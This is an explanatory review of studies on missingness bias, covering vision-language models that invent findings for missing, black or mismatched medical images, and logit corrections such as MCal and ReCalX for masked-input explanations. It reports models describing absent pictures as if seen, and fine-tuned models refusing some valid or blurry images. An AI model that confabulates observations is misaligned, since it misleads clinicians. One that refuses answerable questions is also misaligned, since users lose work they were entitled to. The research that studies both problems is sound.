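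A mirage can be correct. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard benchmarks with the pictures or videos removed, and the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. Lucky guesses explain some of this. On four-option questions, a model that scores 75% with pictures would keep a third of its accuracy by guessing at random without them, and on yes/no questions it would keep more.

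Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model with no image input on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a collection of questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Luck can't explain this result, so the wording of the questions and answer options must have contained enough clues to pick the right option.

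They also removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its picture, which left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. On MicroVQA, which has microscope images and up to five options per question, GPT-5.1's accuracy with pictures fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The filter probably leaves questions whose wording points towards a wrong answer, so the filtered score may understate how well the model uses pictures.

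Telling GPT-5.1 that the picture was missing and asking it to guess lowered its accuracy on all three benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues suggest that acting as if a picture were present lets the model draw on patterns that it doesn't use when it guesses openly. A simpler possibility is that the extra instruction makes its answers more cautious. In either case, a test in which the model is told to guess will underestimate how many questions it can answer without pictures.

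### Black pictures and wrong pictures

A failed upload may leave a model with no picture, but software can also send it a black frame or another patient's scan. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on 1,000 questions from ten subject areas, including X-rays, documents and video frames. They asked each question four times, with the right picture, an all-black one, a wrong one from the same area and a wrong one from another area. Across the three invalid conditions, the mirage rate ranged from 45.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 88.2% for Idefics3-8B. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) found similar rates, from 57.3% to 75.0%, in 14 models tested with related, unrelated, blank and noise images.

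Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages most often with the black picture, 73.9% of the time, compared with 37.5% for a wrong picture from the same area and 23.7% for one from another area. The comparison slightly favours the wrong pictures, because a reply that described what a wrong picture showed did not count as a mirage, and a black picture shows nothing to describe. The rates are also too high overall, because another language model judged the replies, and people who checked a sample confirmed only about 60% of the mirages it had flagged.

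Older models rarely pointed out mismatches between a patient's description and a medical image. In *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025), Claude 3.5 detected 35.0% of these mismatches, Llama 3.2 Vision 15.3%, GPT-4o 8.8% and Qwen2-VL 1.0%.

Other studies measure only the effect on accuracy. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) replaced the images in 60 questions from the Italian medical licensing exam with a blank placeholder. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by more than 25%, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 by less than 10%. A small drop may mean that a model ignores images, or that it normally uses them but can work out the answer from the case description alone.

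### Prior, clue or placeholder

A model's answer to a question about a missing image can have three sources. The model may have learned from its training text which findings are common. The wording of the question may reveal the answer. Or the model may be responding to the placeholder, which is missingness bias in the strict sense. Comparing several kinds of absence, each corresponding to a way of removing part of an input, helps to distinguish these sources.

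| In place of the right picture | Counterpart when hiding part of an input | What can affect the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Token dropping | Learned prior, clues in the question |
| A black, white or noise image | A fill value | The same, plus the placeholder |
| Another picture of the same kind | Independent filling | The same, plus what that picture shows |

If a model gives the same answers with no picture, a black picture and the wrong picture, those answers come from the text. If its answers change between no picture and a black one, the placeholder is responsible, because the question has not changed. Testing with the wrong picture can identify a model that treats a black frame as invalid but ignores real scans. None of these comparisons separates the learned prior from clues in the question, because both are present every time. To separate them, the investigator has to change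 the wording, or train a text-only model on similar questions as Asadi and colleagues did.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, come closest to this design. They asked models whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding, such as fluid around the lungs, and repeated each question with no image, with random noise and with a photograph of a cat. The table gives the share of "yes" answers among the questions each system answered. RAD-DINO is a classifier that receives only the image, without a question.

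| System | No image | Noise | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | Declined every question | 0% (declined 45%) | 0% (declined 86%) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 30.5% | 0% | 0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| RAD-DINO | Cannot run | 76.6% | 84.0% |

The choice of placeholder affects the models' answers. Gemma-4 declined all 1,852 questions when there was no image, but answered "no" to more than half of them when given the noise image. Qwen3-VL answered "yes" to some questions without an image, but to none when given any image. "No" is defensible because a photograph of a cat doesn't show fluid around the lungs, but it isn't a sound judgement about the patient.

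RAD-DINO is the clearest case of missingness bias because it receives no text, so it has neither a question to take clues from nor a prior learned from text. It still reported most of the findings when given an image of plain noise. The vision-language models in the table tended in the opposite direction on the same image, so the direction of the bias depends on the model as well as the placeholder.

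The learned prior also differs between models. MedGemma-27B-text, a medical language model that cannot take images, answered "yes" to 92.6% of the questions. This made it 91.8% accurate on a set of questions where every finding was present, 4.5 percentage points more than Gemma-4 scored with the X-rays. On another set, where slightly more than half the correct answers were "no", it scored 46.4%.

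These yes/no results don't match the lean towards disease that Asadi and colleagues found in Gemini 3 Pro. Both the models and the questions were different. "Is there a pneumothorax?" can be answered "no", whereas a request for a final diagnosis calls for the name of a condition. Testing the same model with both questions would show how much of the lean comes from the request.

### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

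Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced each X-ray with real ones from other patients, which avoids unfamiliar placeholders. One replacement had the same correct answer as the original, and the other had the opposite answer. Changing the patient also changes many details unrelated to the finding, so the first swap is a control for the second. Qwen3-VL changed 48.4% of its correct answers when the correct answer was reversed and 25.7% when it stayed the same. The change in the finding therefore accounts for the difference of about 23 percentage points.

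Gemma-4 and MedGemma-1.5-4B also followed the finding to some extent. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed only 15.0% and 13.6% of its correct answers under the two swaps, so its answers hardly followed the finding. LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medical images, answered "yes" to every question, whatever the X-ray showed.

Differences in accuracy are harder to interpret than changed answers. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) subtracts a model's accuracy on blank images from its accuracy on real ones and interprets a negative result as a sign that the model relies on language shortcuts. A negative result doesn't quite show this, because a model that uses images badly, for example by mistaking ribs for lesions, would also score higher on blank images.

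A reply can refer to the picture at length even though the picture made no difference to the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared real, grey and shuffled images on medical questions. For a model trained with images by reinforcement learning, 70% of replies contained new claims about the image, and in about 61% of those the answer stayed the same whichever image the model received. Such claims are therefore poor evidence that the model used the image, although an unchanged answer doesn't prove that it ignored the image, because two images can support the same answer. Rewording the question is a similarly limited test. MedGemma-27B was consistent across rewordings in *PSF-Med* (2026), but 84–89% of its answers also agreed with those it gave without visual information, so some of the consistency may come from the text alone.

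### The most likely missing picture

Ahmed and colleagues suggest why models answer questions when the picture is missing. In training, the correct answer always comes with the correct picture, and the model is penalised by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. Ignoring the picture raises the average penalty by the amount of information the picture adds once the question is known. If the question alone makes one of two answers 95% likely, using the picture perfectly can reduce the average penalty by at most 0.20 nats, compared with 0.69 if both answers are equally likely. Training therefore gives little incentive to use the picture in such cases, and none to decline to answer when it is missing.

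They then suppose that the model fills the gap with pictures that usually go with the question:

p(answer | question, no picture) = Σ p(answer | question, picture) × p(picture | question)

The sum runs over possible pictures and is approximately the model's answer for the most likely one. If the probabilities of the pictures are right, the full sum is the ideal output A for a missing picture, so the problem comes from the approximation. Suppose 40% of the brain scans that people ask about show a stroke, 35% a tumour and 25% nothing unusual. The full sum gives a stroke a probability of 0.40, but an answer based on the most likely scan describes a stroke as if the scan showed one.

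On this account, the model's mistake is to report one possibility as an observation. A lean towards disease need not be a mistake in itself, because people get scans when they have symptoms. A classifier with fixed labels can at best output A, but a model that writes text can point out that there is no picture. The account remains a hypothesis, since the formula depends on an assumption about how the model fills the gap. *Mirage Probes* (2026) lists such internal assumptions about the picture, along with priors from text, as possible sources of mirages, and tests whether a model's internal activations show when a reply is likely to be one.

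### Teaching a model to decline

If models answer questions about missing pictures because their training never includes such cases, adding some should help. Ahmed and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different mixtures of examples. After training on valid pictures only, mirages rose from 44.7% to 96.4% of replies to invalid pictures. Adding black pictures, with a refusal as the correct reply, eliminated mirages on black pictures but left them at 91.6% on pictures that did not match the question. The model had learned to recognise the placeholder, much as a ResNet trained on grey patches learns to disregard grey, but not to check whether the picture fits the question.

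Adding both kinds of wrong picture reduced the overall rate to 6.1%. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid pictures left the rate at 77.3%, so general practice in refusing does not explain the drop.

The full method first trains the model to match questions with their pictures. It lowered the rate of mirages to between 2.9% and 18.1% across the ten models. The remaining mirages were mostly replies to wrong pictures from the same subject area. But the trained models also refuse some valid pictures. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, such refusals rose from 2.6% to between 3.5% and 25.0%, depending on the training run.

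Refusals also become more common as a valid picture gets blurrier, rising from 29.2% to 63.0% in one run. This is sensible for a medical assistant, but it means that blurring part of a picture to explain an answer can produce a refusal. Deletion tests have the same problem with text.

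## Brain scans read as healthy, and a correction applied to the model's outputs

Sridhar and colleagues trained a vision transformer to find tumours in brain scans. In their leading example, the model correctly predicts "tumour" from the whole scan and from only some of the patches that matter to the diagnosis. But when they black out patches that don't matter, it predicts "healthy", although the tumour is still visible.

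The same thing happened across many scans, with predictions balanced on clean scans and shifted towards "healthy" on masked ones. This happened even when Sridhar and colleagues left the central patches, where a tumour is most likely to be, unmasked.

This class skew is harder to notice than the one on ImageNet. "Crossword puzzle" is obviously the wrong label for a photograph of a flatworm, but "healthy" is a plausible label for a brain scan, and these scans normally have a black background. Someone who runs LIME on this model might find that hiding a patch of ordinary tissue makes "tumour" less likely, and mistakenly conclude that the model relies on that tissue.

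Lost content could explain part of the shift. A tumour can push neighbouring tissue aside, so patches that don't show the tumour may still contain signs of it.

### Fitting a correction to the logits

Other remedies change the fill value, the model's training or its internal layers. MCal leaves all of these alone and changes only the logits that come out of the model. If z is the list of logits for a masked input, the corrected logits are

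R(z) = Wz + b

For m classes, W is a grid of m × m numbers and b is a list of m numbers. The brain scans have four classes (three kinds of tumour and "no tumour"), so the corrector has 20 numbers to fit, compared with about 86 million in the transformer, ViT-B/16.

To fit the corrector, Sridhar and colleagues run the model on clean inputs and record the class it predicts for each, which they use as the target instead of the true diagnosis. They then mask random features of the same inputs, run the model again and record the logits. Finally, they choose W and b to minimise the average cross-entropy, −ln p(c), over all the pairs. Here c is the class predicted for the clean input, and p(c) is the probability that the corrected logits give to that class for the masked one.

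The size of the bias depends on how much of the input is missing, so the paper recommends fitting a separate corrector, with its own W and b, for each masking rate. When LIME runs the model on a masked copy, the program counts the hidden features and applies the corrector fitted for the closest rate. Fitting one corrector took at most five seconds.

In their example, the model rates a masked scan 70% healthy and 30% tumour, and MCal changes this to 40% and 60%. With two classes, adding 1.25 to the "tumour" logit would produce this change. The same addition would switch the answer from healthy to tumour for every masked scan that the model rates between 50% and 78% healthy, so b works like the threshold shift in contextual calibration. W can also adjust one class's logit based on another's, for example by raising "glioma" whenever "pituitary tumour" is high.

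### What the corrector can recover

Fitting trains a corrector to predict, from the masked input, the model's prediction on the whole input. If the corrector could use everything visible in the masked picture and any formula, its best output would be the average of the model's clean predictions over all pictures that match the visible part. That is the ideal output A, except that it averages predicted classes rather than probabilities. Frye and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate nearly the same thing. MCal is a much smaller version of that network and takes only the masked logits as input.

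So MCal can't help if masking has destroyed the evidence before it reaches the logits. If a masked tumour scan and a masked healthy scan produce identical logits, their corrected logits will also be identical, whatever W and b are. MCal can only help when the bias shifts the logits but leaves the classes distinguishable. Sridhar and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial data in which three clusters of outputs have drifted towards the wrong classes, and the correction raises accuracy from 59.33% to 93.00%. They argue from their experiments that missingness bias in real models is also often a "superficial artifact" of the outputs rather than a deep flaw.

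The main objection to conditional filling also applies to the corrector, because of the link to A. If the rest of a dog's face is enough to infer "dog", the corrector will hide the model's reliance on the snout.

### Results on eight medical datasets

Sridhar and colleagues tested three base models. ViT-B/16 classified brain scans, chest X-rays (CheXpert) and microscope images of breast tissue (BreakHis). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered multiple-choice medical exam questions (MedQA and MedMCQA). XGBoost classified hospital records (PhysioNet), measurements of breast cells (Breast Cancer) and recordings of fetal heart rate (CTG).

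They hid up to 15/16 of the patches in each image and up to nine tenths of the words or table cells. Hidden patches became black, hidden words became a made-up word ("UNKWORDS"), and hidden table cells took the column average. They chose image patches regardless of content, so some of the patches they hid in a brain scan were already black.

They compared MCal with five alternatives:

- Another fill was the average colour for images and deletion for words.
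- Retraining fine-tuned the model on inputs with each feature hidden half the time.
- Built-in masking used attention masks for the two transformers and empty cells for XGBoost.
- Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number.
- Vector scaling multiplies each logit by its own number and adds a constant.

The table gives figures from the draft that Sridhar and colleagues submitted for review. They measure the divergence between predicted classes on masked and clean inputs, averaged over masking rates, and lower values are better.

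| Dataset | No correction | Another fill | Retraining | Built-in masking | Temperature | Vector scaling | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.00067 | 0.140 | 0.116 | 0.127 | 0.00743 |
| CheXpert | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.165 | 0.202 | 0.00882 |
| BreakHis | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.186 | 0.166 | 0.00429 |
| MedQA | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.0268 | 0.157 | 0.0948 | 0.00094 |
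| MedMCQA | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.781 | 0.113 | 0.00901 |
| PhysioNet | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.00559 | 0.0814 | 0.117 | 0.119 | 0.00501 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.00568 | 0.213 | 0.102 | 0.108 | 0.00002 |
| CTG | 0.106 | 0.0702 | 0.00661 | 0.285 | 0.106 | 0.0920 | 0.00335 |

MCal had the lowest divergence on seven of the eight datasets, and retraining had the lowest on the brain scans. If the clean predictions were spread evenly over the four brain-scan classes, a divergence of 0.118 would correspond to one class growing from 25% to about 47% of predictions. MCal's divergence of 0.00743 would correspond to growth to about 30%.

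Hiding patches from a vision transformer with an attention mask has the same effect as dropping their tokens, which left little bias on ImageNet. Surprisingly, built-in masking here reduced the divergence only slightly on two image datasets and increased it on the brain scans. The loss of content is probably not the reason, because the retrained model kept its predictions in nearly the same proportions when patches were missing. A more likely reason is that a transformer fine-tuned on complete medical scans handles incomplete sets of patches badly. Jain and colleagues found in a control that retraining on incomplete sets changed little, but they tested only a transformer trained on ImageNet photographs.

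The exam questions are a cleaner test than the scans in one respect. If the predicted classes are answer letters, each letter means something different in every question, so losing part of a question gives little reason to prefer one letter. Llama's shift is therefore hard to explain by lost content. On MedQA, an attention mask reduced the shift from 0.161 to 0.0268, while deleting the words left it at 0.150. This may be because deletion closes the gaps in the text and an attention mask doesn't necessarily do so. The attention mask helped much less on MedMCQA.

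For tabular data, Sridhar and colleagues describe filling missing values with the column average both for the uncorrected model and for the "another fill" comparison. The two sets of results should therefore match, but they differ by 0.042 on Breast Cancer and 0.036 on CTG, perhaps because the random masks or the way of computing the averages differed. Until someone explains the discrepancy, differences of that size between other methods on these datasets don't mean much, though MCal's improvement is much larger.

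### Two baselines that could hardly win

Temperature scaling could not have done well on this measure. It divides all the logits by the same positive number T, which makes the model more or less confident but keeps the same class on top, as *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) points out. The divergence counts only predicted classes, so temperature scaling should not change it. In most rows it barely changes, but on MedMCQA it is 0.781, four times the uncorrected value, which is unexplained. A fitted temperature below zero would reverse the order of the classes and could produce such a figure, but so could an error elsewhere.

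Vector scaling can change the predicted class, so its poor results say more. They probably don't show that MCal's full grid W is necessary, though. With two classes, only the difference between the two corrected logits matters. Under vector scaling, this difference is

v₁z₁ − v₂z₂ + (b₁ − b₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the multipliers. A full grid also gives a number times z₁, plus a number times z₂, plus a constant, so it can do nothing that vector scaling can't. Breast Cancer has two classes, malignant and benign, yet vector scaling scored 0.108 there and MCal scored 0.00002. The difference must come from how Sridhar and colleagues fitted the two. Vector scaling normally learns from clean inputs, whereas MCal learns from masked ones at each rate, and that is probably what made it work.

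This would help with problems that have many classes. The grid for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would contain a million numbers, and fitting that many to a small set of examples tends to reproduce chance patterns. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), whose *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* popularised these corrections, found temperature scaling surprisingly effective. The full grid did poorly in their tests because it overfitted, according to *Neural Clamping* (2022). For problems with many classes, Sridhar and colleagues suggest vector scaling or a penalty on large values. They did not test MCal on ImageNet, so it is unknown whether correcting the logits could restore the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that classifies half-hidden photographs no better than chance.

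### Matching totals and matching predictions

If 37% of the clean Breast Cancer predictions are "malignant", roughly the share among the patients, then MCal's score on this dataset corresponds to a change of only 0.3 percentage points. But the divergence compares only totals, so the model could predict the right number of malignant cases and still get the patients wrong.

The risk is greater for MCal than for most methods because, at the minimum of the cross-entropy, the average corrected probability of each class equals that class's share of the clean predictions, at least on the examples used for fitting. Fitting the constants in b is enough to produce this match, so a corrector with W set to zero would also achieve it, even though it would ignore the scan completely.

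Sridhar and colleagues compared accuracy with and without MCal at every masking rate on the brain scans, MedQA and PhysioNet. The corrected models were about as accurate as the originals or more accurate, including on clean inputs, and using a separate corrector for each rate worked better than using a single corrector for all rates. These results rule out the possibility that the corrector merely assigns classes in the right proportions, and they support the claim that the logits still contain usable evidence after masking.

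MCal copies the model's clean predictions, including the wrong ones, so it can lower accuracy, as acknowledged in the draft. This is the right choice for explanations, because they should show what led to the model's mistakes. If a model mistakes a harmless cyst for a tumour, an investigator wants to know which part of the scan led to that mistake, and a corrector fitted to the true diagnosis would partly hide it. The share of masked scans whose corrected prediction matches their clean one would be a more direct check of MCal than accuracy.

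### One corrector against one retrained model

The comparison with retraining gave MCal an advantage. Sridhar and colleagues fitted a separate corrector for every masking rate but fine-tuned only one model, hiding each feature with a probability of one half. In a table with 100 columns, that procedure hides between 40 and 60 of them about 95% of the time. The fine-tuning therefore included almost no training examples with 10% or 90% of the cells missing, although the test included both.

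In an appendix experiment where MCal also has to use a single corrector for all rates, it typically does worse than retraining. Sridhar and colleagues suspect that the separate correctors explain MCal's lead in the main results. When they trained for longer on the three tables, with 25,000 steps and 50 maskings of each example, the ranking of the methods varied.

A fairer test would retrain one model on masks of every size, as Madsen and colleagues did for text. On present evidence, MCal takes far less compute than retraining and often works as well, but nobody has shown that it works better than retraining done well. Sridhar and colleagues presented MCal at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and no independent team seems to have published a replication yet.

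### Why an empty cell can act as a fill value

XGBoost accepts empty cells, but leaving them empty raised the divergence from 0.102 to 0.213 on Breast Cancer and from 0.106 to 0.285 on CTG. The way its decision trees treat empty cells may explain the increase.

Each node of a tree compares one feature with a threshold, for example "is blood pressure below 140?", and sends the case down the "yes" or the "no" branch. A missing value can't be compared with the threshold, so Tianqi Chen and Carlos Guestrin, who introduced the program in *XGBoost* (2016), gave every node a default branch for such cases. As *DP-XGBoost* (2021) describes, during training the program computes the benefit of each possible split twice, sending the cases with missing values down one branch and then the other, and keeps the better direction. If patients with no blood-pressure reading mostly turn out healthy, the default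 will lead towards the healthier branch.

When the training table has no gaps, both computations give the same result, so there is no reason in the data to prefer either branch. The default then depends on how the programmers chose to break the tie.

Users disagree about what XGBoost does in that case. In pmarini's forum thread, *xgboost handling of missing values for split candidate search*, one reply gives "yes" as the default branch and another suggests the branch that most training cases took. The first reply includes a demonstration on a table of mushroom data with no marked gaps, in which every default was "yes". But the table's format leaves out zeros, and XGBoost treats left-out entries as missing, so it may have learned those defaults from the zeros. The demonstration therefore doesn't settle the question. According to the help page *Missing Values* for H2O, another program, its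 trees send such cases the way most training cases went.

If the default were always the "yes" branch of "is the value below the threshold?", an empty cell would follow the same path through each tree as an impossibly low number. The built-in support for missing values would then amount to filling them in, with a much stranger value than the column average. A fetal heart recording with half its cells empty would get the same prediction as one with absurdly low readings in those cells. If the default were always "no", empty cells would be treated as absurdly high readings.

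This would explain the results on Breast Cancer and CTG, since the public versions of both tables have no gaps. On PhysioNet, empty cells lowered the divergence from 0.117 to 0.081. Hospital records usually contain many gaps, so the trees may have learned useful defaults there. However, the improvement is no larger than the unexplained differences between the two columns that both use averages. The explanation could be tested by deleting random cells from the CTG training data, retraining XGBoost and checking whether the bias disappears.

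A default learned from real gaps may reflect why doctors skip a test, which is the problem described earlier for erased troponin results. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) raises the related concern that models given simple fills and a list of which values are missing may come to depend on that list in complicated ways that make their decisions hard to interpret.

### What convexity guarantees

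Sridhar and colleagues prove that MCal's fitting objective is convex in W and b. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so the fit won't get stuck in a poor solution, as training a whole network might. They also conclude that the fit will always converge to the same solution, but convexity alone doesn't guarantee this.

Many different correctors give exactly the same probabilities. Adding one list of numbers to every row of W shifts all the corrected logits of an input by the same amount, which cancels when the logits are converted to probabilities. Adding a constant to every entry of b doesn't change the probabilities either. With four classes, 5 of the 20 numbers in W and b are therefore redundant.

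The redundancy does not affect predictions, but it can change explanations. For example, adding the model's original "healthy" logit to all four logits from a brain-scan corrector leaves every probability unchanged, but the corrected "glioma" logit now also varies with the original "healthy" logit. LIME run on the "glioma" logit will score the patches differently for the original and modified correctors, even though both fit equally well. Running LIME on probabilities, or on the difference between two logits, avoids this.

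Sometimes no best corrector exists. On unmasked inputs, the highest logit always belongs to the class that the model predicted, so making W larger keeps lowering the cross-entropy towards zero without ever reaching it. The same can happen with masked inputs when there are few examples to fit. The fitted corrector then depends on when the fitting stops, which was after 5,000 steps in these experiments. A penalty on the squared size of W and b would give the fit a single solution and also limit overfitting.

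### Correcting the confidence and keeping the class

*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) proposed a more cautious correction, ReCalX, a few months before MCal. ReCalX aims to calibrate the model, so that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence should be correct.

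ReCalX divides the logits by a temperature that depends on how much of the input is hidden. If the logits of two classes differ by 2, the model is 88% confident in the higher-scoring class, and a temperature of 2 lowers this to 73%. Decker and colleagues divide the masking rates into bands, typically ten, and fit one temperature per band using masked examples and their true labels. A few hundred clean examples are enough to fit the temperatures.

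They explain the need for this with a formula for how useful a set of visible features S is to a model. They define this usefulness, v(S), as the amount by which the average cross-entropy falls when the features in S become visible, starting from a fully masked input. It splits into three parts:

v(S) = D(P‖f₀) + I(f_S; Y) − CE(f_S)

Here P is the true distribution of the classes, f₀ is the model's output with everything masked, and f_S is its output on the visible features. I(f_S; Y) is the information f_S gives about the true class Y, and CE(f_S) is the calibration error of f_S. Only I(f_S; Y) measures the information the model gets from the features.

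If two classes are equally common and the model assigns 90% probability to "healthy" when everything is masked, D(P‖f₀) is 0.51 nats. Knowing the class perfectly provides only 0.69 nats of information. Any set of features therefore gets 0.51 nats of credit just because the model's prediction on the fully masked input is so poor. The calibration error has the opposite effect, making features look less useful than they are.

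Calibration errors under masking were large. The table shows the worst error over all masking rates for four ImageNet classifiers when the fill value is zero. The "one temperature" column shows the error after ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on clean images.

| Model | No correction | One temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
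| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Using a single temperature made the vision transformer worse, presumably because the value that suits clean photographs makes it too confident on masked ones. Blurring the masked regions instead of setting them to zero reduced the transformer's uncorrected error to 0.037, but ResNet-50's stayed at 0.416. The error usually grew with the masking rate, but ResNet-50's was largest at low rates, which is a good reason to fit the correction separately for each rate.

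Better calibration also seemed to help the explanations. On a table of electricity data, removing the three features that explanations ranked highest and retraining the model raised its loss by 33% when the explanations used ReCalX and by 24% when they didn't. This test retrains the model, so it has the same weakness as ROAR. With ReCalX, LIME and SHAP explanations of the image classifiers also changed less when Decker and colleagues altered the photograph slightly.

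Their theorem about explanations of single predictions is much weaker than the experiments. It bounds the average squared difference between an explanation and the one that a perfectly calibrated model would give. As printed, the bound is twice the worst calibration error plus about 4.9, and it holds with 95% probability. Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the squared difference can't exceed 4. The bound is therefore uninformative for Shapley values, even with no calibration error.

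ReCalX can't correct the error in the brain-scan example. A positive temperature never changes which class scores highest, so the model would still predict "healthy", only with a different confidence. ReCalX would score the same as no correction on the divergence that Sridhar and colleagues use. They mention ReCalX as closely related work that addresses confidence rather than class skew, but leave it out of their comparison.

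Decker and colleagues deliberately keep the predicted class unchanged. They warn that arbitrary changes to a model's outputs might distort the behaviour the investigator set out to explain, so they allow only corrections that preserve the information in the outputs. However, a correction can preserve information without preserving predictions. If W can be inverted, anyone could recover the original logits from the corrected ones, so no information is lost, but the answer may have changed from "healthy" to "tumour".

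### Explanations of the corrected model

When an investigator runs LIME through MCal, the scores reflect both the original model and the corrector. If each masking rate has its own corrector, MCal applies different formulas to the outputs for a copy with 5 of 16 patches hidden and a copy with 8 hidden before LIME compares them, so part of a patch's score can come from the difference between the formulas.

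Whether that matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how a hospital's software will respond to a scan with a damaged area needs the uncorrected outputs, because "healthy" is what the software will output. Correcting for the effect of the black patches makes sense if the question is what the model relies on in complete scans, since the patches are then only a way to test the model. Unlike ROAR's retrained networks, the corrected model still uses all the features that the original computes, so it is a closer substitute for the original.

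Sridhar and colleagues tested explanation quality only on the brain scans, with a single corrector. LIME and SHAP both scored better on sufficiency, which measures how far the model's score for its original class falls when only the top-ranked patches remain. But the values plotted in the draft exceed 10, and a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the scores are almost certainly logits. A corrector that halved every logit would halve this measure without changing the ranking of any patch.

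The other measure they report, sensitivity, is how far the score falls when the top-ranked patches are hidden. It also went down, which they interpret as the model becoming more robust. Hase and colleagues call the same quantity comprehensiveness and take a higher value to mean a better explanation. Smaller logits would lower both measures. Repeating the test with probabilities, or comparing the two rankings on the same model, would show whether the explanations had improved.

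The remaining evidence consists of selected examples. For some brain scans, the correction led LIME to give less weight to patches at the border, where Sridhar and colleagues expect few relevant features. That would be an improvement if the model ignores the borders. But the model might use them if, for example, the healthy scans had come from a different scanner that left a different margin.

The researchers also applied MCal to GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model available to them only through OpenAI's interface. One exam question asked the model to choose between four drugs. Before the correction, the word "suprapubic" (above the pubic bone) dominated the explanation. Afterwards, "hematuria" (blood in the urine) and "pain" were given more weight. Blood in the urine is a typical sign of poisoning by cyclophosphamide, one of the four options, so the new explanation looks more like a doctor's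 reasoning.

Sridhar and colleagues say this still needs review by medical experts and further tests of faithfulness. An expert could confirm that "hematuria" is the important clue, but not that GPT-4o-mini used it. The example does show that MCal can work without access to a model's weights if the company supplies the logits for the answer options, though many commercial interfaces don't provide them.
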